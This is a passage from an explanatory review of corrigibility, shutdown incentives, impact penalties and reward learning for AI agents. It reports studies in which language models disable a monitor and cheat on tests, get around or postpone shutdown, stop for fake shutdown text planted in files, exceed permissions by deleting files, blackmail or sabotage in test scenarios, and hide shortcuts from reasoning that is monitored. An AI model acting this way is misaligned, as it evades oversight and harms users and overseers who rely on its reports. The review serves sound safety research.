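The objective about the switch conflicts with the original list, in which Soares and colleagues asked for agents that tend to repair a broken switch. The objective penalizes any change in the probability that the switch works, so an agent that raised this probability from 0 to 1 by repairing the switch would lose as much as one that broke a working switch.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, but only under strict conditions. Let W be the sum of the weights, with the weight on the task multiplied by the largest possible task reward. The theorem requires each safety objective to have a margin greater than 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The margin for caution can't exceed the weight on caution, which is the fourth largest and therefore less than a quarter of W. Both conditions can hold only if γ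 is below 1/9. A reward two rounds away then counts for less than an eightieth of an immediate one, so the theorem as stated covers only agents that give little weight to future rewards, which already have the least reason to resist shutdown.

Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can also do harm if the person in charge approves harmful actions. To show that people benefit overall, Nayebi assumes a vigilant overseer, who always switches the agent off when her evidence suggests that its action would be worse than shutting down. This assumption comes from *Human Control* (2023), in which Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt define a variant of corrigibility and prove that it keeps users from harm.

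### A bonus for accepting updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) shows how to modify almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. The designer first gives the agent a way to refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to put effort into blocking updates in other ways. The designer then scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates, and gives the agent that score whether it refuses or not. A small bonus for accepting updates makes accepting the better choice. The designer also sets the discount factor to 0, so the agent considers only its immediate score.

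Hudson's example resembles the gridworld by Leike and colleagues, which has a shutdown tile and a button that disables it, except that Hudson's agent can also refuse to shut down. Suppose reaching the target gives a reward of 10, the detour to the button subtracts 2, the tile triggers a shutdown request half the time, and accepting the request gives a bonus of 1.

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
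|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 8 | 9 |

The agent goes straight to the target under both goals, but it refuses to shut down under the original goal and accepts under the transformed one. A bonus for shutting down could have made it loop back over the tile to trigger more requests. Hudson's bonus avoids this because the agent gets it for accepting updates in general, even if none arrives. The agent also accepts an update it considers mistaken, so its deference doesn't depend on trust.

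Hudson defines corrigibility as accepting updates sent through "designated channels", and represents this with a function that returns 1 if an update came through such a channel and 0 if it didn't. One of Hudson's experiments has two kinds of shutdown tile, only one of them designated, and the agent is meant to disable the other kind. That makes sense if the other signal comes from a thief, but someone who unplugs a robot because it is about to hit a child isn't using a designated channel either. Hudson acknowledges that those who control the channels could redirect an agent from the public good to private interests, and says that society must take care over who may send updates and which ones. Deciding when the function returns 1 therefore settles most of the political question about deference.

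Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them cheating. When the prompt instructed them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time, though they still cheated in about 92% of cases. Hudson counts this as a success, since the transformation is meant to make a model accept shutdown without changing its other aims.

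### What the guarantees cover

The designs keep different parts of the 2015 list:

| | Accepting correction | Not manipulating people | Repairing safety measures | Keeping new agents correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues, button conditions | Shutdown | Where it affects the button | Dropped | Kept |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Shutdown, if the human errs rarely | Not modelled | Not modelled | Not modelled |
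| Thornley | Shutdown | Where it affects the button | Dropped | Dropped |
| Cullen and colleagues | Shutdown | Where it affects the time of shutdown | Dropped | No guarantee |
| Nayebi | Shutdown and approval of actions | False statements | Penalized | Kept, if they inherit the objectives |
| Hudson | Shutdown and new goals | Where it blocks updates at some cost | No incentive | Kept, given a list of unsafe ways to create agents |

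The off-switch game gives a robot more reason to repair its switch than the table suggests. A robot that gains 0.3 from a reliable human's judgment would give up as much as that to repair the switch. Hudson's agent has no such reason, because it scores its actions as though it would refuse every update.

Nayebi thinks that corrigibility is "no longer a hazy ideal" but a principle that engineers can implement and audit. In this view, the proofs guarantee corrigibility given reliable signals for properties such as deference and truthfulness, so what remains is the ordinary work of training accurate signals. There is a good case for this attitude. If an agent lies, engineers can check whether the truth signal failed or whether the weights were too close together. They have no similar check for the instruction to build a system that understands it may be flawed. Stated assumptions also let critics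 be specific. Thorstad could identify the assumption that fails when somebody makes a request, and anyone can calculate the discount factor at which Nayebi's theorem stops applying.

This is a strong argument for proving things about simplified agents, but a weaker one for calling them corrigible, because that word leads people to expect everything on the original list. The guarantee is also only as good as the labels it assumes. An engineer who trains a signal for "wait" or "designated channel" has to collect examples, and whoever labels them decides what people are entitled to control.

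### Shutdown tests in 2026

Language models have no labelled action for waiting, and recent tests suggest that whether they allow a shutdown depends heavily on how people word the instruction. In a 2026 experiment that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to allow it reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had found that three models stopped resisting completely when the instructions also explained that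 the way to allow shutdown was to keep asking for the next problem.

Much of the apparent resistance may therefore have been confusion about which of two instructions to follow. Grok 4's results are harder to explain this way, since the model still resisted in 67% of cases after the researchers had said that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in October by inserting shutdown requests into recorded programming work. In some runs, the models could check a digital signature on each request, which is a working example of a designated channel. On one set of tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply with 23% of requests when it couldn't check them, but complied with all of them when it could. Qwen 3.8's failure rate fell from 47.5% to 11.7%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose slightly, from 6.7% to 8.5%.

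Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working, and gave the models no way to check signatures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely disobeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Fable 5 stopped for one. A model that stops for any text containing the right words would do well on a test that counted only stops, but it isn't deferring to the people in charge.

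Some models verified a request and carried on anyway. In one case Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then asked to postpone it because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". In another, it received a request to stop because it had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it could process, and wrote that it needed to apply its fix before the budget ran out.

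## What counts as a side effect, and who decides?

One of Nayebi's five objectives penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals, whatever they are. The idea comes from research on side effects, and much of its appeal is that it seems to need no theory of what is good. If a designer penalizes change in general, as Amodei and colleagues suggested, a robot might avoid harm without being told what people value.

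Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write such an impact penalty as

r − β × d(s, b)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, b is the baseline (the state to compare it with), d is the distance between the two, and β determines how much that distance matters. They want the penalty to treat two irreversible acts differently. A robot crossing a room shouldn't break a vase to save a few seconds, but a robot making an omelette has to break some eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from breaking the vase but not the large reward for the omelette.

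### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square. But eating the sushi would count as an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer.

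Another option is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats in that baseline too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in a second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent keeps being penalized while the rescued vase is intact. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects its reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break.

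*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. With this baseline, the agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

Krakovna and colleagues scored the agents from 0, for the behaviour they wanted to prevent, to 1, for the best possible. These are the results for one of their distance measures, discounted relative reachability:

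| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on a belt |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 | High |
| Inaction | Near 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | Near 1 | High |

An agent with no penalty did well in both worlds, so the harm reflected in the two zero scores came entirely from the penalty meant to prevent it.

Stepwise inaction misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the time of the comparison. By the time it breaks, it was already on the belt one step earlier, so it also breaks in the baseline. The remedy is to simulate and compare two futures, one where the agent acts and then does nothing more, and one where it does nothing from the start.

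The simulation also causes problems. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. Unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation assumes that the agent does nothing after opening the door, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase immediately and gains nothing by closing the door. Closing the door is common sense and putting the rescued vase back on the belt was perverse, but in both cases the agent undoes its own effects. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline allows the sensible kind of undoing while preventing the perverse kind. A designer has to know which effects were the point of the task to tell the two apart.

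### How far is too far?

The distance measure raises similar problems. One simple measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability:

d(s, b) = average over all states x of max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

R(b, x) measures how easily the agent can get from b to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach x at all and 0 if it can't, so the distance is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but no longer can.

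Suppose a world contains only ten vases, each either whole or broken. There are 1,024 possible states, and a robot that hasn't broken anything can reach all of them. If it breaks one vase, it loses the 512 states in which that vase is whole, so the distance is 0.5. Breaking a second vase raises the distance to 0.75, and breaking all ten raises it to 0.999. By this measure, breaking ten vases is only about twice as bad as breaking one. If we replace one of the vases with a person, who is either alive or dead, killing that person also scores 0.5.

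Krakovna and colleagues note that people care much more about being able to reach some states than others, and suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That would fix the example, but the weights would express how much people value different things, and the penalty was meant to make it unnecessary to specify that.

Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues proposed, measures goals instead of states. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get in state s by taking action a and then pursuing that reward as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

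R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

where λ plays the part of β. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, keeping flowers in a vase and stacking boxes:

| Action | Flowers | Boxes | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Walk through the vase | 2 | 6 | 8/16 = 0.5 |
| Walk around the vase | 9 | 5 | 2/16 = 0.125 |
| Pick up a better gripper | 14 | 10 | 8/16 = 0.5 |

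If the short route earns 1 and the detour earns 0.9, the robot takes the detour when λ is between about 0.27 and 7.2. At lower values it breaks the vase, and at higher values it stays where it is.

The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, so picking up a tool is as bad as breaking the vase. Turner and colleagues designed it this way because an agent that disables its off switch can achieve more than one that gets switched off, and a penalty on losses alone would let it disable the switch.

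Even with this rule, comparing single steps isn't enough. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996, as in the experiments. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1, whereas it would be 250 if the comparison were with an agent that shuts down. A version of the method without lookahead disabled the switch, while the full version, which looked nine steps ahead, passed all five gridworld tests.

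Turner and colleagues say their agents avoided side effects "without specification of what counts as a side effect". That is true of the formula, and it is impressive that as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough. But the experimenters still had to decide what counted as a side effect in each test. In one gridworld, a pallet is moving towards a person, and stopping it counts as interference. That makes sense if the pallet is a delivery, but if it is about to run the person over, the same moves on the same grid would be a rescue.

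### SafeLife and after

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which coloured cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for jobs such as removing red cells, and the side-effect score measured how much it disturbed green ones. With a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network produced from random exploration, the agent did between 28% and about 75% as much damage as an ordinary agent, depending on the task. It earned less reward than the ordinary agent in one of the four tasks and at least as much in the others. At high values of λ, it stopped moving.

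At the time, this was strong evidence that the method could work outside tiny gridworlds. But it doesn't show that the method can identify harm, because the damage score counted only green cells, which the game's designers had decided should be protected.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), included the method in a wider study of how to stop AI systems from gaining power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the penalty for language-model agents. It replaced the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers and adjusted λ automatically to keep violations at a target rate. People still choose the safe default action, the overseers, the target rate, and what counts as a violation.

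### The values in the penalty

Lindner and colleagues argue that designers can't avoid such choices, because a baseline should represent a safe policy and doing nothing is not safe for a car on a motorway. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that if the baseline is doing nothing, an agent driving on a winding road is always compared with a crash, so it can spill coffee all over the seats without penalty. A designer could use "keep following the road" as the baseline instead, but that requires knowing what safe driving is.

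The distance measure also requires a notion of value. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and loses λ units of reward for each kilogram of waste. Suppose one reaction makes 100 units of product and 10 kg of poison, while another makes 100 units and 50 kg of oxygen. The rewards are 100 − 10λ and 100 − 50λ, so the AI chooses the first reaction for any positive λ below 10. At λ = 10, it might as well shut the plant. No positive λ makes it choose the second reaction. The designer has to specify that poison is worse than oxygen, and Lindner and colleagues consider how to specify such values an open problem.

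The choice of λ or β also depends on what people want. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty in each gridworld and kept the one that scored best on the hidden performance function. This is a fair way to compare penalties at their best, but designers outside a gridworld have no such function.

By the third of the four tests, then, the penalty has at least three free parameters with moral content. They correspond to questions that people argued about long before robots existed.

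- Is it worse to do harm than to allow it? With inaction as the baseline, an agent that watches a child drown pays nothing. If the penalty covers every change, as in attainable utility preservation, the agent may even pay for a rescue.
- Harm compared with what? The car's passengers are worse off in a crash than on a safe drive, but no worse off than if the driver had let go of the wheel.
- Whose status quo is it? Lindner and colleagues explain that penalizing change assumes people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. That is a reasonable assumption about a living room. But if a factory has been pouring waste into a river for years, an agent that cleans the river changes it a great deal, and the people downstream never chose the starting point.

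A measure of side effects also depends on whose abilities it counts. Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent can do. Suppose a robot locks a medicine cabinet and keeps the key. The robot can still open the cabinet, so it has lost almost none of its own abilities, but the patient can no longer get her pills.

### Two formal definitions of harm

The most common philosophical answer to the second question is that an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. The harm of an action is how much better off the person would have been, on average, under some default action, counting only the cases where she would have been better off.

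Their main example is a disease that kills half of the people who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. If we assume that a treatment works equally often on people who would have recovered without it, the results are:

| | Survive | Die, but would have died anyway | Die because of the treatment |
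|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 10% |

An agent that maximizes survival has no preference between the treatments, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. Richens and colleagues represent this preference by subtracting λ times the harm from the patient's utility, so any positive λ favours treatment 1. Their formal definition of harm captures a difference between the treatments that survival rates alone can't show.

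The answer still depends on the default. Suppose a doctor gives patients no treatment. This harms nobody if the default is no treatment, but if the default is treatment 1, it harms the 30% of patients whom that treatment would have saved. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when judging a drug, and standard medical practice when judging a negligent doctor. Both suggestions are sensible, and choosing between them means deciding when letting someone die counts as harming them.

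Judging harm by comparing the outcome with that of a default action also produces counterexamples. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake. Rebels were about to attack the camp and kill everyone in it. The refugees would have been no better off without the bombing, yet the drone surely harmed them. The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded from problems like this that the concept of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and should be replaced with better-behaved concepts.

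Beckers and colleagues solve the drone case with a more careful definition of causation, which lets us hold some facts fixed when we ask what would have happened without the bomb. If we hold fixed that the rebels didn't kill anyone, the refugees would have lived without the bomb, so the bomb caused their deaths. They then say that an act harms someone if it causes her to end up below a default level of well-being.

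Their definition also allows omissions to cause harm, for example when someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. Strangers could have saved the plants too, but they hadn't promised to, and somebody has to put that difference into the model.

In another of their cases, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its driver, Bob, needs up to 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence without alerting him. Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been if the cars had collided. He says he could have swerved around the other car. Whether the car harmed him may depend on whether the default is a collision with the other car, an ordinary drive without injury, or whatever Bob would have managed himself.

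Beckers and colleagues expect people to disagree about the default and consider this a strength of their definition. For example, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life can express this as a disagreement about the default. This seems right, because the definition settles the puzzles about causation, which had nothing to do with values, and shows where the moral disagreement lies. Leaving the default open is a problem only if an engineer chooses one and then reports that the machine caused no harm.

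### Is a rough penalty good enough?

A designer who mainly wants to prevent disasters may not need to settle these questions. Naiff and Goel (2023) argue in *Low-impact agency* that people agree much more about what has a large impact than about what is good. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland had a large impact, but not that it was bad. Overestimating impact is also fairly safe, since the agent then only does less than it could, so if two people disagree about how large an impact is, the designer can use the higher estimate.

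The penalty would still have to be based on some judgment about what matters. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an AI works out that its actions will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by the amount of matter displaced, killing everyone on Earth is trivial by comparison. But a designer can rule this out with a very crude list of things people care about. People who disagree about euthanasia or the value of a vase could probably agree on such a list.

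This is a good defence of impact penalties for a machine that can stop safely, such as an office robot. It is weaker for the car on the motorway, where doing less can kill people. It also assumes that some value of λ makes the agent both useful and harmless. Naiff and Goel describe the usual plan of starting with a very high λ and lowering it until the agent does its job, but they warn that the useful range may be narrow or hard to recognize. They also point out that an agent penalized for gaining abilities could build a second agent without the penalty, or talk a person into acting for it.

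### From impact to permission

Recent tests of language-model agents mostly check instead whether the agent did something the user hadn't authorized. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage as every change an agent makes except those the user authorized and a little routine bookkeeping, such as marking an email as read after replying to it. In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a customer's complaint. Four of the eleven models tested also added a comment to a related ticket in the company's records, which nobody had asked for, though it may not have bothered anyone.

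Across 201 office tasks, the models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, caused collateral damage in 15.2% of runs. The rate falls to 7.6% if only changes visible outside the company count. Three annotators judged 106 of the changes without knowing the benchmark's answers. They reached no clear majority on 28, but their judgments matched the benchmark's answers on 72 of the other 78. So the boundary of a user's permission is usually clear, but it was unclear for about a quarter of the changes they judged.

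Asking the user would settle many of these cases. When the researchers told three of the models to ask before sending anything outside the company or changing anything the user hadn't named, collateral damage fell by 52% to 71%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points. Models may also have trouble learning when to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports training small models on examples of actions to avoid. When it was unclear which contact a user meant, none of the trained models learned to ask.

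Coding agents have the same problem. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to tidy a folder that contained some junk and an old-looking file with the only copy of a company's passwords. Three deleted the passwords. In paired tests, Claude Code never exceeded its permission when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but exceeded it 17.1% of the time when the researchers removed that part of the prompt. Qu and colleagues therefore think a test that states the boundary in the prompt measures only whether an agent can follow the text, not whether it can work out the boundary.

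In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) use a looser standard, scoring agents on whether they did something surprising that went beyond what a reasonable user would expect. Three recent models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. These scores are reassuring, but they depend on the judge's view of what users can reasonably expect.

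Permission is a better standard than distance for most office work. It lets an agent make an enormous change if the user wants one, and it counts a single unwanted email as a fault. It also makes clear that the user decides. But a user can authorize an agent to do things that harm other people. If a landlord tells an agent to send eviction notices to every tenant, and it does exactly that, the collateral damage by this standard is zero. *Task Success Is Not Enough* states explicitly that it measures compliance with authorization, not harm.

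Some of those affected can't give or refuse permission. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents will give up resources to avoid killing animals. An agent that kills the animals to save money may have stayed within its instructions.

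## Does training on a reward instil the value it was written to express?

A developer who wanted an agent to care about animals could reduce its reward each time it killed one. Even if everybody agreed on the size of the penalty, the trained agent might not care about animals. It might spare them only in situations that resemble its training, or only when it expects somebody to check.

### Two robots with the same rewards

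Suppose a robot is learning to tidy a nursery. It gets a reward of 1 for binning a piece of litter, −1 for binning anything else, and 0 for leaving an object alone. Its network detects two features of each object: whether it looks like litter (x₁ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't) and whether it is on the floor (x₂ is 1 or 0 in the same way). The robot bins the object with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(2 − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂))

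where w₁ and w₂ are weights that training adjusts. Under a standard method called policy gradient, each time the robot bins something, each weight changes by

α × reward × (1 − p) × x

where x is the matching feature and α determines the size of the steps.

Now suppose that everything on the floor during training is litter, and everything else is a toy on a shelf. The two features are then always equal, so every reward changes both weights by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. One robot might finish with w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0, and another with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 4. Both bin litter on the floor 88% of the time and earn the same rewards. Then a child leaves a drawing on the floor. The first robot, which responds to litter, has a 12% chance of binning it, and the second, which responds to the floor, has an 88% chance.

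The reward function already covered drawings, since binning one loses a point. But neither robot encountered a drawing on the floor in training, so that part of the function never affected the weights. A developer who thinks of drawings can scatter some on the floor and continue training, and the two weights will diverge. A real network, however, responds to far more than two features, and nobody can arrange for all of them to occur separately in training. Where features always occur together, the network's behaviour depends largely on what it was like before training.

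### What a reward does to an agent

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that researchers often misunderstand what rewards do. On Turner's view, a reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it. It doesn't measure how good an outcome is, and the agent need not come to want reward.

Turner's test is whether an agent would rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a can, and the robot realizes it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason to expect that it would. Training has strengthened its habits of finding and picking up rubbish, and none of these habits involves the button. Pressing the button would train the robot to keep pressing it, and a robot that wanted the rubbish put away could foresee that this would leave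 the rubbish lying there.

One objection is that training favours agents that collect more reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that if a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches some goal, training favours wanting to reach the goal as strongly as it favours wanting reward. If the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours wanting red objects. Evolution favoured genes that spread, but it did not produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes. Turner also dismisses theorems guaranteeing that an algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, because they assume that the agent keeps trying everything, and a real agent that did so would soon die.

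Turner wants designers to ask which habits of thought a series of rewards would build, instead of looking for an objective that would be safe to maximize. On this view, a penalty of 5 for breaking a vase is good if it produces a careful robot, whatever the vase is worth. People would still need a standard for judging whether the robot was careful, and a reward function could serve as one.

In a comment on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system that understands its situation will tend to get more reward by doing whatever it expects to be rewarded for than by trying to complete the task, so training should push it to do that. He thought limited exploration would make an agent care about the task instead only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition".

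Steven Byrnes answered that an agent might come to want to do the task early on, while the reward still matched the task. If it was clever enough by then, it could avoid experiences that would change what it wanted, as people avoid addictive drugs. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if the reward goes wrong only in rare situations, such as when the agent could seize the button, but less plausible if the reward is always slightly wrong. An agent that learns from human ratings can almost always score a little higher by working out what the raters like, and it can't avoid being rated.

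Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient methods and had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. Starting from one probably weakens the argument. The robot had no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, graders and reward-seeking machines before its reinforcement learning begins. By Turner's reasoning, if a thought about pleasing the grader leads to a reward, training will strengthen that thought.

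The recent paper *why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek V4 Pro games a task depends on what it believes about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earns points. A blind habit would not depend on such beliefs. But a model that only wanted people to think it had finished the job would respond to them too, so the tests fit the view that it wants reward for its own sake but don't show that it does.

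Neither view assures a designer that rewarding kindness will make an agent value it. If Christiano is right, the agent may be kind only as long as kindness earns rewards. If Turner is right, it wants something that accompanied the rewards in training, which might be kindness or might be the sight of a grateful face. Turner's view is more hopeful because it allows an agent to acquire a real attachment, as Turner thinks people do when they come to care about dogs.

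### A penalty for talking about shortcuts

Google accidentally tested what a model learns from a penalty. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well without doing the job properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes before answering. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking no shortcuts, or by taking them without writing about them.

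Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run. But solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If 26% more of these features means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80.

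Suppose a model earns an average reward of 0.6 for honest work and 1 for taking a shortcut, but loses 0.5 if it mentions the shortcut. Honest work then earns more than an admitted shortcut, which earns 0.5, but an unmentioned shortcut still earns the most. The penalty, which the developer meant to express disapproval of shortcuts, therefore discourages the model from mentioning them.

The run was small and wasn't part of training a production model, so the exact figures may not carry over. For comparison, in a similar Google run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

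A model's written reasoning may also become less informative even without such a penalty. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Rewarding the means

Google knew what it wanted to discourage, but developers who infer a reward from people's choices can mistake what people want, because people choose many things for the sake of something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

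This confusion might seem fairly harmless, since an agent that gets rewards for useful steps should at least take them. Marklund and colleagues show that it can be disastrous, using a world with only three states. A farm robot can stand in for their abstract agent. The robot waits for a crop to ripen, which takes 100 days on average and earns nothing. It then spends a day sharpening its scythe, at a reward of −1, because nobody wants sharpening for its own sake. The next day it can harvest, which earns 100 and sends it back to waiting, or it can sharpen the scythe again. The aim is the highest average reward per day. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 for sharpening:

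| Policy | True average | Learned average |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpen once, then harvest | 99/102 = 0.97 | 105/102 = 1.03 |
| Sharpen for ever | −1 | 5 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximizes the learned reward will sharpen its scythe for ever, which is the worst it can do by the true one.

Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by treating the learned reward as a mixture:

learned reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

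The value of a state includes everything that follows from it. Sharpening has a reward of −1, but its value is about 97 higher than that of waiting because a harvest can come next. Setting β to 6% gives sharpening a learned reward of about 5, and in this example any β much above 2% makes the robot sharpen for ever. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed β above zero if the harvest is large enough and the wait is long enough.

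This mistake is easy to make with the standard way of learning rewards. The method assumes that people compare two clips of behaviour only by what happens in them, but people also think about what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step, and people judge by reward plus future value, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

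In a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top rung, so the agent stayed there.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to put off a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first, then longer and longer. If the AI's reward comes from professionals' comparisons of transcripts, that reward will probably count a one-minute delay as good in itself. A cured patient stops coming and brings no more reward, so the AI earns the most reward by repeating one-minute delays and never curing anyone.

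The theorem covers only the three-state world, although Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever large rewards are rare and useful steps are easy to repeat. It also assumes an agent that maximizes its reward, which Turner doubts that training produces. Designers can avoid the trap with the kind of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, which would give the robot no extra bonus for sharpening a second time. But to use it, they have to know that people value sharpening only as a means.

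### Training on reasons

Alice could avoid most of this trouble by telling her assistant why she eats vegetables. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether reasons also help in training. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it had a goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time. They then trained it on different sets of examples:

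| Training examples | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar situations | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with more ethical reasoning | About 3%, or 1% with more examples |
| Advising people who face dilemmas | About 1% |

Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of resisting almost the same temptations did little good. Kutasov and colleagues also selected examples by their scores from the preference model Anthropic used in human-feedback training, but this worked even worse. They think this model, like Claude itself, was a poor guide to how to behave in such situations.

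The advice examples looked much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on them still produced the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and without this step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

The difference also appeared in a separate automated audit, where training on similar temptations did not reduce misbehaviour and the model that learned from the advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included similar temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

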